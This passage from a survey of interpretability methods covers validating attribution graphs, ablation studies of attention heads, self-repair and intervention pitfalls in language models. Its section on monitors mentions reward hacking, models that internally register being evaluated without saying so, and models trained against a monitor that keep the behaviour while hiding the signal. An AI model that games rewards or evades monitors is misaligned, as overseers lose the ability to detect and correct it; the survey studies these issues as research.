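Because the replacement model may work differently from the original, Ameisen and colleagues tested its graphs by changing features in the original. One test used the sum 36 + 59, which Claude 3.5 Haiku answers correctly. The graph had separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. Suppressing the features for 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning would predict 92.

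For a broader test, they ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the change in later features. The *influence* of one feature on another, which combines all the paths between them, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. This is good evidence that the graphs can show which features affect one another most. But the test did not cover whether effects were positive or negative, and a rank correlation does not show whether the estimated sizes were right.

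The direct edges were also almost certain to pass. The graph and the experiment used the same frozen attention patterns, so removing a feature had to change the input of any feature it fed directly by nearly the predicted amount. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the later effects are the informative part of such a test. If A feeds B and B feeds C, suppressing A is nearly guaranteed to lower B but may not lower C.

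A third, more demanding test made the same change in the replacement model and the original, then compared how their activations responded. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. The errors grew from layer to layer, and the sizes of the responses diverged even more than their directions. These graphs are therefore much more trustworthy for short chains of influence than for long ones. The test kept attention frozen in both models, so it did not measure what happens when an intervention also changes where the model attends.

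A specific claim can be easier to test than a whole graph. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for saying that a model plans a rhyme. The model's features must predict the rhyming word before the model writes it and must causally affect that word.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter general standard. An attribution is faithful only if it predicts the effects of interventions within a stated tolerance and training prepared the model for those interventions. Ameisen and colleagues' method would not meet the second condition, because they trained the transcoder on ordinary activations but often had to push features to negative values to change the output noticeably. When a prediction fails under such a change, the graph may have been wrong about the original prompt,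 or the replacement model may have been unreliable so far from its training data.

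## Checking co-activation groups by ablation

A map built only from co-activation needs an experimental test even more than an attribution graph does, because it doesn't use the model's weights. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Yongzhong Xu ran such a test on three language models with about a billion active parameters each. Xu grouped attention heads by co-activation, ablated one group from each clustering, and compared the damage with that from ablating random groups of the same size.

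### How Xu chose and tested a group

For each of 2,000 texts, Xu recorded the largest attention weight that each head gave to any token when the model made its prediction. Xu counted a head as active on a text if this weight exceeded the head's median across all the texts. Xu then fitted Ising couplings, as Bhalla and colleagues had done for SAE features, and clustered the heads by the size of their couplings.

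The clustering program takes the number of clusters as an input. Xu tried five numbers and kept the one whose clusters best matched existing labels for the heads, such as "previous-token" for a head that attends mainly to the token before and "first-token" for one that attends mainly to the start of the text. Xu then picked one cluster to ablate, favouring clusters whose labelled heads shared a label and whose heads were coupled much more strongly to one another than to other heads.

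The ablation set the outputs of the group's heads to zero. Xu measured its effect on three quantities:

- the *loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token;
- the accuracy, which is how often the correct token ranked first;
- the correct token's *logit*, its raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities.

Xu repeated the ablation with five random groups and calculated how many standard deviations the candidate group's effect was from their average effect (z). A candidate group passed if ablating it raised the loss, lowered the accuracy and the logit, and had a clearly different effect from ablating the random groups on at least one measure.

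| Model and text | Group | Change in loss | Average change, random groups | z for loss | z for accuracy | z for logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, synthetic | 5 heads in layer 0 | +1.85 | +0.60 | 1.83 | −1.97 | −2.68 |
| Pythia 1B, synthetic | 25 heads in 7 layers | +2.69 | +1.47 | 2.05 | −1.16 | −2.06 |
| OLMo 1B, natural | 10 heads in layers 0 and 1 | +1.44 | −0.12 | 36.4 | −50.6 | −50.9 |
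| Pythia 1B, natural | 9 heads in layers 0 to 3 | +0.05 | −0.24 | 1.95 | −9.9 | −52.5 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B, natural | 22 heads in 8 layers | −0.65 | −0.08 | −5.64 | −0.22 | −2.97 |

OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B are *dense* models, which use all their weights for every token. All four of their groups passed, although Xu calls the 25-head group a weak pass. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, and its group failed.

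OLMo's ten heads on natural text are the most convincing case. Ablating them cut accuracy from 28% to 10%, whereas every random ablation slightly lowered the loss. We can learn little from the two synthetic-text tests about how OLMo and Pythia continue repeated patterns, because the models hardly did so even before ablation. OLMo got only 1% right. Its loss was 9.5 and Pythia's was 9.9, while guessing equally among OLMo's roughly 50,000 tokens would give 10.8. This limits what we can conclude about OLMo's five heads on synthetic text, even though ablating them did a little more damage than ablating all sixteen heads in their layer.

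### Why Pythia's loss barely moved

On natural text, ablating Pythia's nine heads lowered the correct token's logit from 12.19 to 9.19, while the loss rose by only 0.05. Xu takes this as a sign of redundancy, with later layers partly rebuilding what the heads had supplied. The definition of the loss suggests a simpler explanation. If zₖ is the logit of token k, then

loss = ln Σ exp(zₖ) − z(correct),

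where the sum runs over all tokens. The correct token's logit fell by 3.00 on average and the loss rose by 0.05, so the first term must have fallen by 2.95. The competing tokens' scores had therefore dropped almost as much. Subtracting 3 from every logit would change no probability at all, so a logit by itself does not measure a model's confidence. The z of −52.5, the largest in the study, mostly reflects a shift that made little difference to the model's predictions. Pythia may well have redundant pathways, but this result is not evidence for them.

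The fall in accuracy, from 28% to 21%, is better evidence that the heads mattered. Accuracy can fall while the average loss stays the same. Suppose the correct token's probability drops from 0.6 to 0.3 on one text and rises from 0.001 to 0.002 on another. The loss rises by 0.69 on the first text and falls by 0.69 on the second, so the average doesn't change. But the correct token may no longer be the model's top prediction on the first text, and the model is still wrong on the second.

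Xu recommends using the logit as the main measure and the loss as a conservative check. I would reverse these roles for the reason just given, or use the difference between the logits of the correct token and a particular competing token, as Munigety did. Shifting all the logits by the same amount doesn't change that difference.

### The mixture-of-experts result

OLMoE sends each token to a few of the 64 experts in each layer. When Xu clustered its heads over all the natural texts, the clusters matched the labels about as well as chance (0.006, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Different texts use different experts, so pooling them might have blurred the pattern. Xu therefore sorted the texts into four sets by the experts they used and clustered the heads separately for each set. In one set of 637 texts, agreement rose to 0.191. Across ten random four-way splits, the best agreement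 averaged 0.085, and 0.191 is 3.05 standard deviations above that average.

That figure measures how well a whole clustering matched the labels. It gives little information about the group that Xu later ablated, because only 2 of that group's 22 heads had a label.

Ablating the group lowered the loss by 0.65 on the 637 texts and by 1.25 on the others, much more than random ablations did. Xu concludes that the heads mostly add noise. The other measures are less clear. On the 637 texts the correct token's logit fell by 1.52, which Xu describes as the wrong direction even though it counts as damage under the study's own criteria. Accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points, about as much as with random groups. Competing tokens' logits must have fallen even more than the correct token's, so the model may just have become less confident in its wrong answers.

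The group was rightly failed, since a 3-sigma statistical pattern had picked out heads whose removal improved the average loss. But this is weak evidence about mixture-of-experts models in general, because the group was scattered and mostly unlabelled, even though it was the best available in that set of texts. The five tests also didn't ablate OLMoE on synthetic text, where its clusters had matched the labels about as well as the dense models' clusters did.

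### How much the random groups can show

A candidate group no different from a random one would still do more damage than all five controls one time in six. Xu's rule even allows one control to match or exceed the candidate on loss, and such a group would meet that condition by chance one time in three. Five values also give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. If the damage from random groups is normally distributed, a z of 1.83 based on five of them corresponds to a one-sided p-value of about 0.085. Each additional control would take only one more pass through the texts.

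Very large z-scores can be misleading too. OLMo's z-score for loss was 36.4 on natural text and 1.83 on synthetic text, although the damage was smaller on natural text. The z-score was higher on natural text because the random groups had nearly the same effect as one another, with a standard deviation of 0.043, compared with 0.69 on synthetic text. With the larger standard deviation, the 36.4 would have been about 2.3. Xu makes the same point and warns against reading the 36.4 as the strongest effect.

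The choice of layers may matter more. For the synthetic tests, Xu drew the random groups from the same layers as the candidate, but Xu reports no such matching for the natural-text tests. Ten heads drawn from all of OLMo's layers would include, on average, fewer than one from the candidate's two layers. Early heads feed everything after them, so ablating almost any ten of them might do unusual damage. The huge z-scores all come from the natural-text tests, while the matched tests gave values around 2.

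Xu also used the labels in choosing the number of clusters and which cluster to ablate. A useful extra control would be to ablate heads with the same labels and layers but weak couplings, which would show what co-activation added. Because Xu ablated only one cluster from each clustering, we don't know how many of the others would have passed. The clusters also depended heavily on the text. In the same model, those from synthetic and natural text had an agreement of at most 0.15.

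### Attention patterns and function during training

Xu also asked whether a head's attention pattern shows when the head starts to matter. Xu took heads that had a given label at the end of training, measured their selectivity in earlier saved versions of the model, and then ablated them there. Selectivity is how much more a head attends to its usual target than to a random position, and the threshold for a label was 30.

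After OLMo had trained on 2 billion tokens, the heads that later became its first-token heads had a selectivity of only 0.6. Ablating them still lowered accuracy by 6.1 standard deviations more than random ablations did. After 1 billion tokens, Pythia's previous-token heads already had a selectivity of 74, but ablating them lowered the loss and did not reduce accuracy. In OLMoE, the selectivity of the first-token heads rose from 30 to 187 between 419 and 838 billion tokens, while the damage from ablating them stayed about the same.

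A sharp attention pattern is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a head to affect predictions. The OLMo ablation shows only that the heads were useful before they developed the attention pattern they are named for. They may have had a different function then, so the ablation does not establish Xu's stronger claim that their function came before their form. In Pythia, the previous-token heads may have been passing on information that no later component had yet learned to use.

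### Where a model looks and what it uses

In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) compared attention with interventions more directly. They studied Laya, a model with 421 million parameters that answers a question by choosing among options. Each option has a short name and a description, and the model computes the option's score at a marker token in front of them. When they moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, a version they had fine-tuned still followed the name on 67% of a sample of 320 synthetic questions.

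Blocking attention from each marker to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 reduced this to 16%. With the names in their original places, accuracy stayed at 90%. The amount of attention from markers to names was a reasonable guide to the important layers, with a rank correlation of 0.73 with the effect of blocking across 13 overlapping windows of four layers. But it would have been misleading in layers 5 and 6, where markers attended strongly to names and blocking had almost no effect.

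Attention to the name did not predict the effect of ablating an individual head, with a rank correlation of 0.01 across 448 heads. A head's effect depends on what it copies as well as where it attends. If one head gives the name 75% of its attention but copies nothing that changes the option's score, it contributes 0, while a head that gives the name 20% and copies a value of 10 towards the score contributes 2. The correlation for ablation is not strictly comparable with the one for blocking, because ablating a head removes everything it does, while blocking removes only its access to the name.

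Intuition was also unreliable. Khan and colleagues wrote down their predictions before the experiments, and 9 of the 12 they could score were wrong. For instance, they had expected the model to read names in the first third of its layers.

They also trained a version on options with altered names, and it followed misplaced names on only 11% of questions. Its markers' attention to names had almost the same profile across layers as before (correlation 0.96). Blocking attention to the descriptions in layers 14 to 17 raised the rate to 56%, so the model was still reading the names but giving the descriptions more weight. The attention profile correctly suggested that the model still read the names, but it didn't show that the model's behaviour had changed.

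### Predicting behaviour without finding its cause

Some researchers think that interpretability should aim to predict behaviour, whether or not it finds the cause. In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (2024), Kaufmann, Li and colleagues reported that attention patterns in small transformers could predict how the models would treat new kinds of input. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues give a fuller account in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025).

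They trained 270 models to classify strings of brackets. The training strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets were all properly nested, and the rest were not, so a model could classify them perfectly by learning either to count brackets or to check nesting. The new strings, such as "())(()", had equal numbers but were not properly nested, so a model's answers on them showed which rule it had learned.

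In that string, the third position is a violation because more brackets have closed than opened by then. Li and colleagues looked for heads whose attention separated violations from other positions on the familiar kind of string. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. Of all the models that mostly followed the rule, 68% had such a head.

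Training settings, such as the number of layers, were an even better predictor than the heads when the researchers had already seen models with the same settings. Given one model that followed the nesting rule and one that did not, the researchers could rank them correctly 95% of the time using the settings and 85% using the heads. For models with unfamiliar settings, the heads were the better predictor, at 73% compared with 54% for the settings, which is close to chance.

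In a second task, 79 models turned English statements into questions. Of those with a head that attended to the main verb's auxiliary, 76% followed the grammatical rule on new sentences. This is modestly higher than the rate for all 79 models, which the reported figures imply was about two-thirds.

Li and colleagues then replaced every head's attention with equal attention to all earlier tokens. Models became worse at applying the nesting rule if they had heads that attended to violations in the new strings, but better if they had heads that attended to the other positions in those strings. A head can therefore be a sign of a rule even though it makes the model worse at applying that rule.

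This reversal appeared when the researchers sorted the heads by their attention on the new strings. But when they sorted them by attention on familiar strings, as they had for their predictions, ablation tended to reduce accuracy for both types. The question task separates prediction from cause more clearly, because ablating the predictive heads changed accuracy on new sentences by less than one percentage point, although backup pathways could hide a real effect.

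### What a monitor needs

A monitor tracks a model's activations and raises an alarm when they suggest unwanted behaviour. It can work even if those activations don't cause the behaviour. In Weichwald and Peters's example, X₂ had no influence on Y but predicted it almost perfectly, so X₂ would make an excellent monitor for Y.

A monitor's value depends on how often it is wrong and what each mistake costs. Munigety worked through an imaginary customer-service tool in which 2% of replies contained an error. At $50 per uncaught error, these would cost $1,000 per thousand replies without a monitor. If each false alarm cost $0.42, a monitor based on SAE features reduced the expected cost to $8.96. GPT-2 small had done almost as well without these features, so a feature can be useful for detection without being necessary to the model. The savings depend on the assumed costs, and real replies would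 be much more varied than Munigety's prompts.

Companies have begun to build monitors for more serious problems, such as *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect it. Detection and control are separate abilities, and Shone and Dunlap tested both on individual MLP neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers, but steering models with them worked about as well as trained methods.

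Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved towards practical uses of this kind. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the text may miss problems. Lindsey writes that this makes improving, evaluating and deploying methods that monitor activations directly more urgent. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

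Some of the new tools translate activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One describes an activation vector in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the vector from those words. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model's activations encoded a belief that it was being evaluated, but its output did not mention this. The researchers checked these cases with independent methods.

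A good reconstruction shows that the description carries information about the activation, but not that every statement in it is true or that later layers use the information. According to Munigety's summary of the work, the descriptions include false claims about the text the model has read, and further training does not make these less frequent. General themes and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more reliable than specific details.

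Causes can still matter to someone who only wants predictions, because a correlation may disappear on new kinds of text. Li and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which features with a causal role predicted errors on unfamiliar inputs better than features without one. But the results of a causal test on familiar data may not hold on new data either. In the bracket models, equalizing attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, and its effects on familiar strings correlated at just 0.24 with its effects on new ones. Correlations and causal results both need checking on the inputs where someone intends to rely on them.

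Prediction is no longer enough when developers want to change the behaviour. If they train a model to avoid setting off a monitor, the model may lose the activation pattern but keep the behaviour. They would have to intervene on the pattern to find out beforehand whether the behaviour depends on it.

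## Where interventions mislead

An intervention shows what happens to the output when one component takes a particular new value. Researchers usually want to draw a broader conclusion, such as whether the component matters for the behaviour. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives two logical reasons why this inference can fail even when the experiment is flawless.

### Two causes that hide each other

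The first is *overdetermination*, where an effect has several causes, any one of which would have been enough. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and it shatters. Either rock alone would have broken it. Someone who removed one throw at a time would conclude that neither rock mattered.

The same thing can happen in a network. Suppose y = min(A₁ + A₂, 1), where A₁ and A₂ are the activations of two components and both equal 0.9. Ablating either component lowers y only from 1 to 0.9, but ablating both lowers it to 0.

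The reverse experiment would find both causes. On an input where A₁ and A₂ are both inactive, switching on either one raises y from 0 to 0.9. Mueller therefore recommends activating inactive components as well as ablating active ones. Activation alone would miss components that only work together. If y is 1 only when A₁ and A₂ are both active, switching on just one leaves y at 0, whereas ablating either one when both are active lowers y to 0.

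Mueller concedes that nobody had yet shown this kind of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of components that push in the same direction usually add up, so ablating any one of them has some effect. But a cut-off can still hide small effects. If twenty components each supply 5% of an output, a circuit search that discards every effect below 10% will discard all twenty.

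In a related case, called *preemption*, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's breaks it before Billy's arrives. Removing Billy's throw alone changes nothing, so an experimenter would have to remove Suzy's first to discover that his could break the bottle.

### Influence that stops partway along a chain

Mueller's second argument is that causal dependence is not always transitive. For example, a hiker ducks because a boulder is rolling towards them, and survives because they ducked, but they would also have survived if the boulder had never moved.

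Suppose B = A and C = B − A. Raising A by 1 raises B by 1, and raising B by 1 while holding A fixed raises C by 1. The edges from A to B and from B to C both pass an intervention test, yet changing A never changes C, because A's direct effect on C cancels its effect through B. A transformer's residual stream allows this kind of cancellation, so researchers have to test the whole path as well as its edges, as they do with merged SAE features.

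If B depends on A and C depends on B, then C also depends on A when every route from A to C goes through B and A can set B to any of its values. Mueller thinks single neurons, attention heads and SAE features rarely meet these conditions. Every route from earlier layers to later ones does go through the entire residual stream between them, but the entire stream is too coarse a unit to explain much.

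Keeping only the components that change the final output can miss earlier steps in the mechanism. Marks and colleagues had mapped how Pythia 70M continues numbered lists, and their circuit included a layer-3 feature for "the next item" with no incoming edges. Mueller searched again, measuring effects on that feature instead of the output. The new search found features for specific numbers, then for lists of numbers, then for increasing sequences. It also found features for numbered citations, which may reflect the sample of text more than the mechanism.

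### How later layers compensate

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured something like preemption across whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, using 1,209 factual prompts. For each layer they computed the *direct effect*, the amount its own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. They then ablated the layer and measured how far that logit fell. For most layers it fell by less than the direct effect, though it should have fallen by at least that much, since an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

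Ablating the attention heads in layer 18, for instance, made those in layer 20 contribute more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses made up for about 70% of what was lost. The model compensated in this way even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and that earlier researchers had suspected of teaching models to compensate.

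Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text in several families of models. They define *self-repair* as the difference between a head's direct effect on a logit and the drop in that logit when the head is ablated. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token, and ablating a head sometimes even improved the output.

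Some of this repair comes from rescaling rather than from another component taking over. Before the model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains becomes slightly larger. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and the ablation increases the scaling by 2%. Removing the head's contribution leaves 14.5, and the rescaling raises this to 14.79, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that rescaling offsets 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

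*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives much better evidence of redundancy than the small change in loss that Xu found in Pythia. It studies GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task that Munigety used, where the model's margin between the two names is 2.57. Ablating the three heads that normally copy the right name changes the margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Ablating all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

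### Backups and counterweights

A component that seems to compensate may have been doing the same thing all along. Suppose two components add their contributions to an output, and we ablate the first.

| | First component | Second component | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, before ablation | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Backup, after ablation | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Counterweight, before ablation | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Counterweight, after ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

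In both cases the output falls by 1 instead of 3, so the self-repair is 2. But the backup does nothing in the intact model, while the counterweight offsets part of the first component's effect and stops when that component is removed.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most self-repair is of the second kind. They studied four models judging whether statements were true. In each, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the model's preference for the right answer. The researchers changed these neurons' signal in steps, which they call doses. A dose λ of 1 is the neuron's normal value, −1 is its value on the matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much each of 81 later units supported the right answer, and modelled this as

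E(λ) = own + γλ.

The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the units, and negative for 52 of those. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at doses in between fairly well, which is good evidence against a backup that stays off until the signal drops below some threshold. But the researchers chose units that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so counterweights may be less common among other units.

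A straight line also doesn't rule out a backup. A unit with E = 1 − λ contributes nothing in the intact model (λ = 1) and 1 when the signal is gone (λ = 0), so it is a backup even though it follows the law. To tell whether a unit that follows the law is a backup, a researcher has to measure what it contributes before the ablation.

One model may contain both backup heads and copy-suppressing heads that respond to ablation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. The backup response grew, while other heads that suppress copying gradually stopped suppressing it. Cutting only the removed heads' direct input to selected backup heads did not reproduce the backup response, so the ablation must have affected those backup heads through some other route.

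### Robust circuits and false connections

Robustness also causes problems for observational methods. *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study* (Srinivasan and Stevens, 2011) discusses work by Kispersky and colleagues on a small, thoroughly mapped circuit that drives the rhythmic movements crabs use to filter food. Granger causality analysis indicated a connection between two types of neuron that do not communicate directly.

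Kispersky and colleagues then tested the method on simulations. The method recovered several three-neuron networks. It also recovered the crab circuit when the simulated neurons fired irregularly, but the false connection returned when they fired in their natural rhythm.

Srinivasan and Stevens attribute the failure to the circuit's robustness. If a rhythm can survive the loss of a connection, the rhythm alone cannot show whether the connection exists. They expect the problem to be worse in vertebrates, where redundant neurons provide the robustness. The circuit that controls breathing in mammals, for example, keeps producing the same output as neurons are removed, until a critical number are gone.

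The simulations support a narrower conclusion, because the successful and failed tests differed in their firing patterns. In a regular rhythm, one neuron's bursts can help predict another's whether or not the two are connected. Still, redundancy can mislead both kinds of method. Granger causality may report a connection that does not exist, and a single ablation may miss a real influence, so when the two disagree about a robust circuit, the intervention is not necessarily right.

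### Activations that never occur naturally

Self-repair complicates an ablation even when the imposed value is normal, and often the value is not normal. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one, so that a value of 2 would favour neither. A researcher who sets the activation to zero on the true statement, meaning to remove the signal, instead reverses it and doubles its strength, because 3 is one unit above the midpoint and zero is two units below it. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, this is a dose of −2.

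Copying values from real inputs can also produce unnatural combinations. If a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that this can happen for almost any shape. They also find that three common methods, including replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, moved real models' activations away from their natural distribution.

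This is harmless to many conclusions if later layers ignore the difference. Grant and colleagues give a small example where they don't. A layer receives four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and has three units:

- u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network sums the units and outputs "class A" if the total is positive. To turn class B into class A, a researcher adds the difference between the two classes' average inputs, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

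| Input | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second case: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first case: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second case: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first case, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second case, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch works in both cases, but in the first it works only through u₃, which is inactive on every natural input. A researcher who looked only at the answer would wrongly conclude that the patch had used the network's normal route to class A.

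### The dispute over patching a direction

In 2023 Makelov and colleagues showed that the same kind of error can occur when researchers patch a single direction in activation space. Suppose an activation has two parts: n, which differs between inputs but has no effect on later layers, and d, which would affect the output but is zero on every input.

Let the original activation (n, d) be (−1, 0) and the one to copy from be (1, 0). Patching n alone changes nothing downstream, and patching d alone replaces 0 with 0. But the two activations differ by √2 along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, so patching that direction adds (1, 1) and produces (0, 1). The output changes because d is now 1, although d carries no information in the unmodified model. A program that searches for directions that change the output could easily select the diagonal.

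Wu and colleagues disputed how often this happens in practice in their reply to Makelov and colleagues. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) provides some evidence on this question. Liu and Chen gave four language models hidden pathways designed to stay inactive on all the test prompts. They then used *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which learns a direction that produces the desired answer when patched.

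When the planted pathways caused unusual activity in individual units, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on a task of choosing "he" or "she" relied mainly on those pathways. On a grammar task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but reached 76% in the largest model. Distance from natural activations was a poor warning sign, because on the "he" or "she" task, successes that depended on planted pathways tended to be closer to natural activations than other successes were.

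This shows that DAS will use a hidden pathway if a convenient one exists, but not that ordinary models have such pathways. Liu and Chen therefore repeated the interventions without planting a pathway. They forced later units back into their natural ranges and checked how much of the effect disappeared. For standard methods, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended heavily on unusual activity.

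They also prevented DAS from using the most obvious directions. In Pythia-6.9B, none of 2,232 successes with one main direction excluded showed this dependence. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of 154 successes on the grammar task did. These results mostly favour Wu and colleagues, but in tests with planted pathways, the check missed one kind of wrong-route success almost entirely. It caught at least 80% of those that pushed individual units out of range, but at most 2.6% of those that used unusual combinations of normal values.

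### Natural and injected signals

An intervention that uses parts of the normal route may not use all of them. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to report the activation of one of their own neurons at an earlier token. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports were accurate on natural text. But when the researchers injected a different value into a late-layer neuron, the reports usually did not match the injected value, because the models had learned to estimate the activation from other information.

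Training on injected values as well mostly solved this. In these models, Tang and colleagues ablated each attention head and measured how much this worsened reports of natural values and of injected values. The most important heads for the two kinds of value overlapped far more than chance would predict, but were not the same. More heads helped report natural values than injected ones. Some of the heads most important for injected values attended to the chosen token when the injected value was large.

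A circuit mapped only with injected signals could therefore leave out heads that carry natural signals. But Tang and colleagues had trained the models on injected neuron values up to ten times the natural range, which may have created the heads that respond to large injections. The experiment does not show how much the routes for injected and natural signals differ in models without this training.

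An intervention's effect also depends on the text. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, tested directions for 50 concepts in four models and found that pushing along the same direction could promote a concept in one context and suppress it in another. A word's starting probability matters too. Multiplying the word's odds by e raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but one of 0.1% only to 0.27%. A weak result on one prompt is therefore poor evidence that a direction has little influence in general.

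### Lesions and stimulation in brains

Neuroscientists have similar problems, with much less control over their experiments. A lesion can reduce activity in distant, undamaged regions that depended on input from the damaged one. Neurologists call this *diaschisis*. Suppose region B drives movement and its activity is max(0, A + s − 1), where s is a movement command between 0 and 1 and region A supplies a constant input of 1. Normally B equals s. Destroying A leaves B at zero for every command, so the animal stops moving even though A carried no information about the movement.

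If component B of a language model only needs a steady input from component A, a researcher could set A to its average value instead of zero, and B would work normally. A surgeon cannot do this with a lesion, because destroyed tissue supplies no input. Lesions can also cut fibres that only pass through the damaged area. Mechanistic Validity's *Causal Evidence* describes the equivalent problem in AI, where an intervention cannot distinguish a component that computes a signal from one that transmits it.

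Brains also change after an injury. If other regions take over during the following weeks, a later test may show little impairment even though the lost region had been important. Self-repair in a language model happens within a single run and leaves the weights unchanged, so researchers can repeat the same ablation as often as they like.

Stimulation can spread too. Current from an electrode excites passing fibres as well as nearby cells, and the resulting spikes can travel backwards along a fibre to neurons elsewhere. Optogenetics limits which cells respond to the light, but it doesn't limit where their signals go next, as in the *C. elegans* atlas. Light can also make many cells fire at once, which they might never do naturally.

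### Remedies and their costs

Ablating components together can reveal backups, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Gong and colleagues avoid most of this work by starting from a known set of important heads. They ablate every other head twice, once with the known set intact and once without it, and look for heads whose effect is larger without it. For the name task this takes 284 evaluations.

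The method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When it started from other groups of three heads whose ablation did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%. The method therefore depends on finding the right starting set, which is difficult if two causes mask each other's effects from the start. Ablating more components at once may also move the model further from its natural states.

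Replacing a component's output with values from other inputs, called resampling, usually disrupts the model less than zeroing it. But the results depend on which inputs are used, so McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 alternative prompts, which requires 15 times as many runs. Resampling also doesn't prevent rescaling. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found that the residual stream shrank on every token they examined when they zeroed the head, and on 91% of them when they resampled it.

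Two suggested remedies are freezing the normalization during an ablation and patching only one path at a time. Freezing later components as well would prevent them from compensating for the ablation, but would also block any real influence that passes through them.

Liu and Chen tried a different remedy for learned directions, penalizing DAS when it caused unusual activity in later layers. On the "he" or "she" task in GPT-2, the penalty cut the share of successes that relied on easily visible planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%, though it also lowered the success rate somewhat. When they also prevented DAS from using the genuine signal, at least 92% of the remaining successes still relied on the planted pathways.

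Measuring several quantities helps expose compensation. A large direct effect with a small change in the output suggests a backup, a counterweight or rescaling, and measuring the later components can help distinguish them. But testing 144 heads on five measures means 720 tests, of which about 36 would pass a 5% significance threshold by chance if no head had any effect. Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing one main measure in advance, but if they choose the final output, they may again miss the components that the model compensates for.

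## Simulated brains and other systems with known wiring

Neuroscientists rarely know the true wiring of the brains they study, so when two methods disagree about a connection, they usually can't tell which is wrong. Animal experiments such as David and colleagues' study of epileptic rats can help with a few regions, but most tests of connectivity methods use simulations. Researchers choose the wiring, generate recordings from it, and count how many connections each method recovers.

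### The NetSim simulations

The best-known test for fMRI is *NetSim*, which Stephen Smith's team at the University of Oxford published in 2011. It has 28 simulations, each with 50 artificial subjects. The first four have 5, 10, 15 and 50 regions and no added complications, according to *Initial Validation for the Estimation of Resting-State fMRI Effective Connectivity*. Others add problems such as feedback or badly drawn regions.

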